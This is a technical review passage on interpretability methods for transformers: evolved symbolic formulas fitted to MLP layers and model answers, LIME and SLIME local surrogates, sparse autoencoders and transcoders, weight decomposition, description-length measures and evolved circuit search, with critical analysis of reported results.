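Symbolic regression works much better when each part of a transformer has only a few inputs. *Weights to Code* (2026) uses a specially designed network, the Discrete Transformer, whose MLP layers consist of separate modules that each take a few inputs and return one number. With so few variables, PySR reliably finds exact expressions such as 2u₁ + u₂. The procedure then substitutes these formulas, and rules extracted from the attention parts, into one another to produce a program that takes the input tokens.

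These formulas are short and match the modules' activations without PCA, and each variable's definition can be traced back to the input. But the method depends on the network's design and can't be applied to Qwen, whose MLP layers mix all 1,536 inputs. The results show that evolved formulas can describe a transformer's MLP layers exactly if the transformer keeps its variables separate.

In ordinary language models, researchers have had some success by choosing the form of the equation themselves. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, replaced the process that produces a network's internal vectors with

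E = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

Here fᵢ is a vector for an element of the input, such as the word "cats", and rᵢ is a vector for its role, such as subject. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. This equation can distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", which would get the same result if we only added up the word vectors. The fitted table W and vector b turn the sum into the network's coordinates.

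The equation's form is fixed, so this isn't symbolic regression. The fitting minimises the error in matching the activations and takes no account of length. McCoy and colleagues then put the equation's vectors into the network and checked whether the network still gave the right output. They report that behaviour remained largely unchanged in small networks and in seven language models, including Llama-3.1-8b and GPT-OSS-20b, on tasks such as arithmetic, logic, code and language.

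They also tested the equation on combinations it had not been fitted to. For example, an equation fitted without any sentence whose subject was "scientist" still worked for such sentences. When they edited a vector to move "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

The equation fits on one line and its variables have names, but the vectors and the table W contain many fitted numbers because most of the representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Unlike the Qwen formulas, the equation describes how the network's vectors encode words and their roles, not how any single MLP layer computes those vectors.

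## Formulas fitted to a model's answers

A formula fitted to a model's answers usually has readable variables, because the inputs and outputs of a whole model tend to have plain meanings, such as two numbers and their sum. Nobody knows what the variables in a formula for a Qwen layer mean. However, a formula fitted to answers describes only what the model answers, not how it reaches them.

Abroshan, Mishra and Khalili (2023), in *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-Boxes Using Primitive Functions*, call such a formula a metamodel, or a model of the model. They use genetic programming to evolve trees whose connections are one-variable functions, such as sines and cubic polynomials, and tune the constants by gradient descent. They compute each tree's fitness without using the model's activations, as the mean squared difference between the tree's outputs and the model's on randomly drawn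 inputs, plus a penalty for each connection.

A formula can match all of a model's answers without describing any of its activations. Suppose a network has two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and outputs the first minus the second. The output is x for every input, so the formula x is exact, but the first unit outputs 0 whenever x is negative. A network with one linear unit could give the same answers. The formula implies only that some activations must change when x does.

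### Arithmetic in a small Llama model

Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to the answers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion weights. The model had to add and multiply three-digit numbers, count the 1s in a string of 1s and 0s, and convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. The prompts asked for the number alone, but the model often wrote out steps first, so a program extracted the final number from up to 250 tokens of text. PySR then treated everything from the question to the extracted number as one function. It selected the following formulas.

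| Task | Correct formula | Selected formula |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | x₀ + x₁ | x₀ + x₁(1.07 + 1/(x₀ − 70.16) − 0.00013(x₁ + 1/(sin(x₁) + 0.80))) |
| Multiplication | x₀x₁ | x₁(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin(x₀))) |
| Counting | the sum of the digits | (1.67 − 0.11x₀)(x₁ + x₂ + (x₁(x₀ + 1.43) − 2.50)(x₂ − 0.53)(x₀ + x₃ − 2.15)) |
| Temperature | 1.8x₀ + 32 | 1/((x₀ − 168.86)(x₀ − 129.65)) + x₀/(x₀ − 51.87) + 33.79 |

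The temperature formula probably contains a misprint. It converts 30 °C to about 32 °F instead of 86 °F, and the search could hardly have selected a formula that far off if the model's answers were mostly right.

Tan and colleagues report that the correct formula was on the Pareto front for every task except counting. They infer that the model mostly gets these tasks right but makes some systematic errors, which the longer formulas would describe. The longer formulas may instead have scored better than the correct one because they fit a few wrong answers.

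### One wrong answer in fifty

The researchers' SymTorch notebook, *LLM Learned Operations*, lists the formulas on each front with their errors, so these two readings can be compared. It uses 50 pairs of numbers between 0 and 998 for addition and multiplication.

The plain sum has a mean squared error of 8,858. Another formula on the list, x₀ + x₁ + 1/(x₀ − 69.006), reduces this to 5,540. The added fraction is about −159 when x₀ is 69 and at most about 1 in size for any other whole number. The model's answer to a sum beginning with 69 must have been about 600 too low for the fraction to reduce the average over 50 pairs by so much. That one answer accounts for 600²/50 = 7,200, or 81%, of the plain sum's error.

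The selected formula accounts for this answer with the term 1/(x₀ − 70.16), but that term badly distorts the formula's predictions for some other sums. For 70 + 500, it predicts about −2,460. The model is very unlikely to give an answer like that, and one could check by asking it.

In multiplication, adding a single fraction to the plain product removes 99.5% of the squared error. One answer about 915,000 too low would account for nearly all of that error. The selected formula uses a sine to single out this answer. The value of sin(x₀) varies irregularly from one whole number to the next, and the fraction becomes large only when the sine is close to 0.053, as it is at x₀ = 933. For 933 × 982, the formula gives about 1,300, while the correct product is 916,206.

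This was probably the pair that the model got wrong. The notebook doesn't print the individual answers, but a recorded answer of 916, the first three digits of the product, would fit the listed errors closely. The error might then have come from the program that extracted the number, not from the model's arithmetic. The sine is also close to 0.053 at x₀ = 132, so the formula gives about −62,000 for 132 × 500.

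PySR's default rule favours such repairs because it limits the choice to formulas whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest on the list. For addition, the cut-off was an error of 1,057, which excluded the plain sum even though it had the highest score. Dropping the cut-off wouldn't have helped with multiplication, where another formula built around the same wrong answer had the highest score.

So for these two tasks, the evidence favours the second reading. The model may still make systematic errors. In the notebook it answers 1,445 to 972 + 373, 100 too high, as if it had carried an extra 1. But none of SymTorch's default operators can extract a digit, so they can't express a rule about carrying in a short formula.

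The model's answers on the counting task show clearer signs of a systematic error. They average 2.92 in the notebook, although random four-digit binary strings contain two 1s on average. The selected formula still describes this tendency poorly, since it gives −4.8 for the string 0000. Tan and colleagues describe six-digit strings, but the formula uses only four digits, like the strings in the notebook. There are only 16 such strings, and a random sample of 25 would contain about 13 different ones, which is very little data for fitting six constants.

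Tan and colleagues suggest that the difficulty with counting may be related to proofs that transformers of limited precision can't count exactly in arbitrarily long strings. That limit is unlikely to matter for strings of four or six digits, because a table of all the answers would be small.

Testing the formulas on new questions would expose most of these problems, since a term that fixes one answer doesn't help with others. *From Embeddings to Equations* (2025) evolves formulas that classify texts and images from a transformer's internal vectors, and uses validation data to choose among them. It selects the least complex formula whose validation score is within one standard error of the best. A rule like this would probably have returned x₀ + x₁ for addition.

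### The same sums by different routes

Even the formula x₀ + x₁ would not explain how the model adds. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied how addition works in three larger models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered between 77% and 98% of these sums correctly.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the vector for a number a is close to a weighted combination of nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The cosine and sine with T = 10 go round a circle once every ten numbers, just as the last digit repeats every ten numbers. Combined with the steady increase of a, this circular motion traces a helix. They propose that the models add b to a by rotating these circles, like the hand of a clock, to get the helix for a + b.

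The researchers chose the form of this equation themselves rather than finding it by search. To test it, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's vector in one layer, and measured how far the model's output moved back towards the right answer. The table gives the largest effect in any layer.

| Replacement vector | Effect |
|---|---|
| The real vector for the right number | 8.34 |
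| Helix (nine quantities) | 7.21 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix therefore achieves 86% of the real vector's effect and outperforms PCA with the same number of components. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a formula to the input of each neuron's nonlinear function. The formula is a weighted sum of a, b, a + b and 12 cosines, with 27 fitted numbers in total. When they used these formulas for the most important 1% of neurons and average values for all the others, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs to the same neurons.

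Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers combine the two helices through identities such as cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but they couldn't isolate this step. They note that some one-layer transformers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, use a different method called the Pizza algorithm. They also cite researchers who argue that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics in particular neurons. The helix for a + b had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, so one model may use several methods.

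All these mechanisms produce the same formula wherever the answers are right. Wrong answers could help distinguish them, but the ones in the notebook don't help much. Errors of 100 and 600 leave the last two digits correct. A model that got the circles right and the steady part wrong would make such errors, but so would one that added digit by digit and got the hundreds digit wrong.

### Formulas around a single input

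A short formula may fit a model near a particular input even if none fits it everywhere. LIME, which Luo and colleagues compared with SRNet, makes this kind of local fit. According to *Green LIME* (2025), it fits a simple model to new inputs and the original model's outputs for them. LIME generates these inputs by randomly changing the one of interest, and gives the closest ones the most weight. The simple model is usually linear, and its coefficients show how each feature affects the output near the original input.

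A linear model can't follow a curve or a threshold. *Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates* reports that LIME's explanations become unfaithful and unstable when a feature's effect varies within the neighbourhood. Fong and Motani (2025) therefore replaced the linear model with an evolved formula in a method called SLIME. It also adds real data points to the random ones and minimises

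Σ π(z)(f(z) − s(z))² + M Σ (f(z) − s(z))²,

where f is the original model and s is the formula. The first sum runs over the random points, with a weight π(z) that falls with distance from the input of interest. The second runs over its nearest neighbours in the data, and M sets how much they count.

SymTorch's *SupraLocal Interpretable Model Agnostic Explanations (SLIME)* demonstrates the method on a network that separates two interlocking spirals. Near the chosen point, the rule "class 1 if x₀ is above 5.84" matches the network's answers almost perfectly. PySR instead selected a rule whose threshold varies between 4.9 and 5.9 with the cosine of x₁, because it reduced the error to zero. But the network puts nearly the whole neighbourhood in class 1, so only a few points can have determined the shape of this rule's boundary.

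### LIME and SLIME on eight datasets

Tan and colleagues compared the two methods on six classification and two regression datasets. For each dataset, they trained a network with two hidden layers and chose five inputs at random. They tested each local model on 500 new points from the same neighbourhood.

In classification, SLIME's formulas agreed with the network's class on at least 95% of the neighbourhood for 28 of the 30 inputs, while LIME's linear models did so for 18. Some of these successes may be easy, because a constant would agree everywhere if the network predicts one class throughout the neighbourhood. A good match at the input also doesn't guarantee a good match nearby. For one record in the adult dataset, SLIME was closer than LIME to the network's probabilities at that record, but its cross-entropy over the neighbourhood was 15.9, compared with 1.2 for LIME.

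The regression results are easier to interpret. The table gives R² for each of the five inputs, with nearby points weighted more heavily.

| Dataset | LIME | SLIME |
|---|---|---|
| California Housing | −39.59, −74.08, −6.64, −30.12, −31.57 | −0.17, 0.21, 0.81, −0.07, −0.18 |
| Concrete | −22.94, −13.86, −54.81, 0.69, −9.38 | 0.21, 0.62, −0.74, 0.81, 0.22 |

A constant equal to the network's average output in the neighbourhood would have an R² of zero. SLIME does far better than LIME on California Housing, but at three of the five inputs it is slightly worse than that constant, and only one of its formulas describes the network well. The errors also imply that the variance of the network's output within these neighbourhoods is at least a quarter of the variance of house prices in the whole dataset, so most of the formulas failed to capture substantial variation.

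LIME's R² values are too low to be a fair measure of how well a linear model can fit. A constant is a special case of a linear model, so a line fitted by least squares to points from the test neighbourhood should have an R² of about zero or better. Tan and colleagues ran LIME with its default settings, which may have fitted it to a different neighbourhood from the one used in the test. Another possible cause is that LIME's linear model can degenerate when the neighbourhood is too small, as Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) describe in *s-LIME*. Fitting a linear model to SLIME's points would show how much of the improvement comes from the evolved formulas.

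All five formulas for California Housing divide by x₅, which in the dataset's usual order is the average number of people per household, and most also contain x₀, the median income. The division by x₅ may mean that the network predicts lower prices where households are larger, but this is at best a hypothesis to test on the network, because R² is near zero at four of the five inputs.

Tan and colleagues propose local formulas to explain components that are too complex for a single formula. Applied to a component, SLIME would at least match the component's activations and not only the model's answers. But the California Housing network has eight inputs, while an MLP layer in Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536. Random changes to that many activations could easily produce combinations that never occur when the model reads text, and much of the search would go into fitting them.

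A smaller neighbourhood would make the fit easier. A network of ReLU units is exactly linear within each of its pieces, so a linear formula fits perfectly if the neighbourhood around almost any input is small enough. But that formula would cover very few other inputs, and each new region would need its own search. A high R² for a local formula therefore means little without the size of the neighbourhood.

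## Other compact explanations of large models and how their accuracy is measured

Most researchers who explain large models split the activations or weights into thousands of pieces instead of looking for short formulas. They count an explanation as compact if only a few pieces are active on any one token, even though the full description can be enormous. Their results are useful to compare with those of evolved formulas because these researchers run similar replacement tests on models of similar size.

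### Superposition

A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French, that a language model represents as a direction in its vector of activations. A model seems to represent far more features than it has units. This arrangement, called superposition, would require each unit to take part in representing many features.

For example, three features fit into two units if their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, projecting the activation vector onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero. The network can therefore recover each feature correctly as long as two are rarely active together. But the first unit's activation is f₁ − 0.5f₂ − 0.5f₃, which mixes the strengths of all three features.

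Because of superposition, a short formula over raw units is unlikely to capture a feature. Reading one feature from GPT-2's vectors may require a weighted sum of all 768 numbers, which takes 3,071 nodes, while PySR's default limit is 30 nodes.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the features mixed together in a vector of activations by rewriting the vector as a sum of a few features from a long list. A transcoder has the same form, but according to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It therefore replaces a computation, as the evolved formulas for Qwen's layers do, while an autoencoder only describes the activations at one point in the model.

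The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes another variant, the cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers. To study one prompt, researchers keep the original model's attention patterns fixed and add a correction for the remaining error in each layer. The replacement model then matches the original exactly on that prompt. The corrections would produce this match however bad the transcoder was, so it is not evidence of faithfulness.

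### How much performance survives

The table compares replacements made without such corrections. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists results for an autoencoder with 16,384 features. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) covers a 410-million-parameter model that predicts cell types. The Qwen rows show losses converted from Tan and colleagues' perplexities.

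| Model | Replacement | Original loss | Loss after replacement | Loss without the part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | sparse autoencoder, for the whole vector at one point | 2.94 | 3.05 | 12.44 |
| Cell model | transcoders, for all MLP layers | 2.48 | 4.63 | 12.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | formulas, for one MLP layer | 2.38 | 2.42 | 2.43 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | formulas, for ten MLP layers | 2.38 | 3.42 | 3.94 |

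The autoencoder avoids 99% of the damage from removing the part it replaces, while the formulas for one Qwen layer avoid 21%. Yet the autoencoder raises the loss by more, 0.11 compared with 0.04. The percentages differ so much because removal does far more damage in the autoencoder's case. Removing Gemma's whole vector leaves later layers with no information to use, and the resulting loss of 12.44 is about what the model would get by guessing uniformly among its 256,000 tokens. Almost any replacement would score well against that control.

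The cell model shows the same problem. Its transcoders avoid 79% of the damage, but they also multiply perplexity by more than eight.

Approximation errors may matter less when a model generates images than when it generates text. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP layers of the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] with transcoders. The new images kept the composition and placement of objects, and differed from the originals mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

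Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measure accuracy more strictly, by finding how far through its training the original model was when it had the same loss as the replacement. Loss falls quickly at first and then very slowly, so a small increase in loss can be equivalent to removing most of the training.

Their method splits weights instead of activations. They write each table of weights as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece responds to one direction in the input and writes one direction in the output. In a language model with 67 million parameters, about 10,000 pieces were in use, and each token needed 205 of them on average.

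With all the pieces switched on, the replacement's loss was 2.72, a level the original model reached after 82% of its training. The original's final loss was 2.71. The compact explanation uses only the pieces marked as important for each token, and its loss was 2.94, which the original reached after 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features replaced a single layer of GPT-4, where the equivalent figure was 10%.

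They also test whether the remaining pieces are unimportant. An optimiser searches for the most harmful way to switch these pieces partly on or off, and they measure how far the model's predicted probabilities move using the KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps and 25 after 160. The claim that a token needs only those 205 pieces therefore holds for ordinary combinations of the others but fails badly for the worst ones. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable. Nobody has run a comparable search for bad cases on evolved formulas for a language model.

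In a comparison with transcoders on all four MLP layers, the weight pieces gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained both methods on the same objective.

### When a better match makes a worse replacement

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, question whether large models need new features. They kept only the most active hidden units in each MLP layer, typically 32 to 128, and set the rest to zero. They then corrected the layer's output with a trained linear map.

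Across several models, transcoders matched the layer's output better than this simple correction did. But the models with the corrected units made predictions closer to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour.

The comparison favours the units, because the researchers trained the linear map partly to reduce the KL divergence, while transcoders are usually trained only to match the layer's output. Without the map, the units did worse than transcoders on both measures in Gemma 3 4B. It would be fairer to compare the units with a transcoder followed by a similarly trained map.

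Their other evidence doesn't depend on that map. Many transcoder features were near copies of single hidden units, reading from and writing to almost the same directions. In most of the transcoders they examined, these copies accounted for around half or more of all feature activations about two thirds of the way through the model. The copies were also the features most likely to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. In a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared.

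This weakens the argument from superposition, at least for the later layers. A hidden unit in these models computes

a = σ(g) × u,

where σ is a nonlinear function and g and u are two weighted sums of the layer's input. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the strongest activations of a unit are about as easy to interpret as those of a transcoder feature, while its weaker activations mix several meanings. Hidden units could therefore be better variables for evolved formulas than principal components. The weighted sums g and u would still be long if a formula had to spell them out.

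### Counting bits instead of nodes

In Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, the length of an explanation is the number of bits needed to send it. Suppose someone wants to send a model's activations to a friend who will accept a small error. With a sparse autoencoder, the sender transmits the decoder once and then a short code for each token. If L₀ features are active out of D, and each strength takes B bits, the code needs at most about

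L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits.

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify each active feature. For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 features, 65 of them active and seven bits per strength, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376. The comparison is slightly unfair, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because the autoencoder loses 7% of the variance. The decoder also contains 19.2 million numbers. At seven bits each, the bits saved per token add up to the size of the decoder only after about 34,000 tokens.

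At the other extreme, an autoencoder could have a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, with only one active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues report a code length of 13,993 bits per token for this case, but their formula gives about 2,006. They seem to have multiplied two terms, 7 and 1,999, instead of adding them. The ordinary autoencoder still has the shortest code, though by a smaller margin.

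Choosing an autoencoder's features by description length can give a different result from choosing them by sparsity. Suppose two independent features are each active half the time. On average one feature is active, and coding them separately takes one bit each, or two bits in total. An autoencoder could instead use three features, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". On average only 0.75 of these are active, but coding each of them separately takes 2.4 bits in total. The three features are therefore sparser but have a longer description.

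Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders with the same reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. The autoencoder with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser autoencoders had features that looked like whole digits, and denser ones had features that looked like small fragments of digits.

This approach differs from minimising error + λ × complexity. Ayonrinde and colleagues set a maximum error and choose the shortest description that meets it, so they need no λ, but someone still has to decide how much error is acceptable. The classical version of the description-length principle removes that choice too, by adding the bits needed to correct the remaining errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, reducing the mean squared error from E₁ to E₂ on n data points saves

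(n/2) × log₂(E₁/E₂) bits.

In the earlier example, four more nodes reduce the error from 0.01 to 0.008. If each node takes five bits to describe, enough to choose among 32 symbols, the longer formula needs 20 more bits. Its lower error saves only 16 bits on 100 data points, so the shorter formula has the lower total, but on 1,000 points it saves 161 bits and the longer formula has the lower total. The penalty for each node therefore shrinks relative to the bits saved as the data grow. As in PySR's score, only the ratio of the errors matters.

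A length measured in bits also includes the definitions of a formula's variables, which the node counts of Tan and colleagues leave out. For a Qwen layer, translating to and from principal components requires 61,440 numbers, or about 430,000 bits at seven bits each. Eight formulas of 30 nodes take a few thousand bits at most, so they make up less than 1% of the explanation's length.

### Explanations written as programs

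A program can express loops and conditions that an ordinary formula can't. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, turned small recurrent networks into Python code. A recurrent network reads a list one element at a time and carries a vector of activations h from step to step:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ).

For each task they trained the smallest network they could find that got every test example right. If its activations fell into tight clusters, their method labelled the clusters with bits or whole numbers. The functions f and g then became lookup tables, and symbolic regression without genetic programming found a formula for each. For bits, the method compared several formulas known to be correct and kept the shortest. For whole numbers, it tried a linear formula and then a brute-force search.

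In a network trained to add binary numbers, the activations formed four clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry bit. The program derived from these clusters adds the two digits and the carry at each step, as people do on paper. Michaud and colleagues used verification software to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which testing on sampled inputs could not establish.

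The method solved 32 of 62 tasks, counting only solutions that were right every time. It failed when noise put a few wrong numbers in a lookup table, and when a network stored information as continuous values instead of clusters, as the networks for finding the most common number in a list did.

Before extracting a program, Michaud and colleagues also changed the coordinates of the activations, which doesn't affect what the network computes. One network adds the last five numbers it has read. In the original coordinates, its program updates five variables by rules such as b − c − d − e + x + 480. In the new coordinates, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them up. Both programs are exact, but a reader can understand the computation only from the second. A search in the original coordinates could therefore have produced a correct but unreadable formula.

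For language models, the closest work is the Python programs that Hayes and colleagues obtained for attention heads. Their appendix gives lower average overlaps between programs and heads than their main text, 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. They score the overlap as

Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â),

where A is the real attention pattern and Â is the program's. Program length plays no part in this score.

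Hayes and colleagues also report that replacing 30–40% of the heads with programs does little harm on six question-answering benchmarks. Deleting the heads instead gave almost the same results, up to about half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. The benchmarks are therefore a weak test of the programs for those heads.

### Small circuits found by evolution

Evolutionary search can also look for the parts of a model that matter, without describing what they compute. *Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) applies it to a transformer that performs symbolic regression, taking a table of numbers and writing a formula symbol by symbol. For each of several symbols, such as "sin" or "log", the paper searches for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and MLP layers sufficient to produce that symbol.

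Their search represents a circuit as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each component, and leaves out every component whose number is above 0.5. It draws many lists from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them, and shifts the distribution towards the better ones. The fitness of a circuit C, where lower is better, is

F(C) = |C| + 100 × Σ max(0, Tᵢ − Sᵢ(C)),

where |C| is the number of components, Sᵢ is a measure of performance and Tᵢ is the level it has to reach. This resembles error + λ × complexity, except that errors cost nothing as long as performance stays above the threshold. Once a circuit is good enough, only its size counts.

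Van Breda and Acar usually removed a component by replacing its activation with an average. They applied three tests. The circuit alone had to perform within ten percentage points of the full model, the model without the circuit had to fall below 25%, and removing any single component from the circuit had to noticeably worsen performance. Of 28 circuits, 13 passed all three.

One of them, for the sine, has 57 components. The full model ranked "sin" among its top three choices for every test formula, and so did the model with only these components intact, but with them removed it did so for none.

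The circuits contain between 40% and 78% of the model's components, so they are small only compared with those from an older method that removes components one after another. Some also outperform the full model. One circuit ranks "log" first in 66% of the cases where it belongs, while the full model does so in 31%. Van Breda and Acar count this circuit as correct, although their formal definition of faithfulness limits differences from the model in both directions and would rule it out. Like the dark-matter formula that outperformed its network, the circuit doesn't reproduce the model's mistakes.

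Van Breda and Acar used the circuits to check two methods that need less computation. One was probing, which trains a small classifier to predict the next symbol from a component's activations. Probes were usually more accurate on components inside the circuits than on those outside, but the difference was statistically significant only for "log". Accuracy was also high outside the circuits, so a component can contain information that the model doesn't need from it. For this reason, they consider probes correlational. Similarly, a formula that matches an activation doesn't show that later layers use that activation.

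The other method, direct logit attribution, ranks components by how much each one affects the score of the right symbol. When van Breda and Acar restored components to a fully disabled model in this order, the first 50 brought no improvement for the sine, and the model needed nearly all its components to recover. They conclude that this ranking is also correlational. That description is slightly odd, because they obtained the ranking by disabling each component in turn, which is a causal test. A better explanation for the poor recovery is that the components' effects are not additive. If either of two components is enough to produce a symbol, disabling only one changes nothing, so both get a low rank.

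### Formulas over sparse features

Nobody seems to have published evolved formulas whose variables are sparse features of a language model. The nearest equivalent is a set of logical rules. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of GPT-2's attention heads and described each output feature with rules about input features. Under one rule, a feature becomes active at "then" if "If" came earlier in the text. Other rules describe when a feature stays inactive, or compare how often two patterns occur.

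About 100 "If … then" rules described most features well. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules fitted them less closely. Such a list isn't short, since 100 rules that each combine two features have 399 nodes when written as one logical formula. The test was also fairly easy, because the rules only had to separate a feature's 100 strongest activations from 100 cases where it was inactive, not predict how strong an activation was.

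A genetic search would have to predict activation strengths, and it would need different data from the random sample used for Qwen. In the GPT-2 autoencoder above, an average feature is active on 0.26% of tokens, so a random sample of 6,000 tokens would contain about 16 examples of it. The sample would most likely contain no tokens where two unrelated features are both active, so the search couldn't discover that they interact. A formula that always returned zero would be exactly right on 99.7% of the tokens. The search would therefore need a sample with many more active cases and a fitness function that gives them enough weight.

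The search would also need a shortlist of variables, because 25,000 is far too many. Friedman and colleagues used the model's weights to select 100 features on one side and 100 partners for each. For an MLP layer, a transcoder's weights could provide the shortlist. The operators should include a maximum, since sparse features switch on at a threshold.

Such formulas could mainly add products of features, because a transcoder's output is a plain sum over its features. *PolySAE* (2026) already models interactions between features by giving a sparse autoencoder a polynomial decoder. But Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that people can understand features only if each one contributes separately, and every product reduces that separation. The replacement test would therefore need the original transcoder as a control, to show whether the products improve the model's predictions enough to justify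 making the explanation harder to understand.

Even a successful formula might describe the dictionary more than the model. Most of the features that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined did not reappear when they retrained the transcoder, so a formula written in terms of those features would have variables that no longer exist. Restricting the search to features that recur would avoid this, but many of the variables would then be close to the model's own hidden units.
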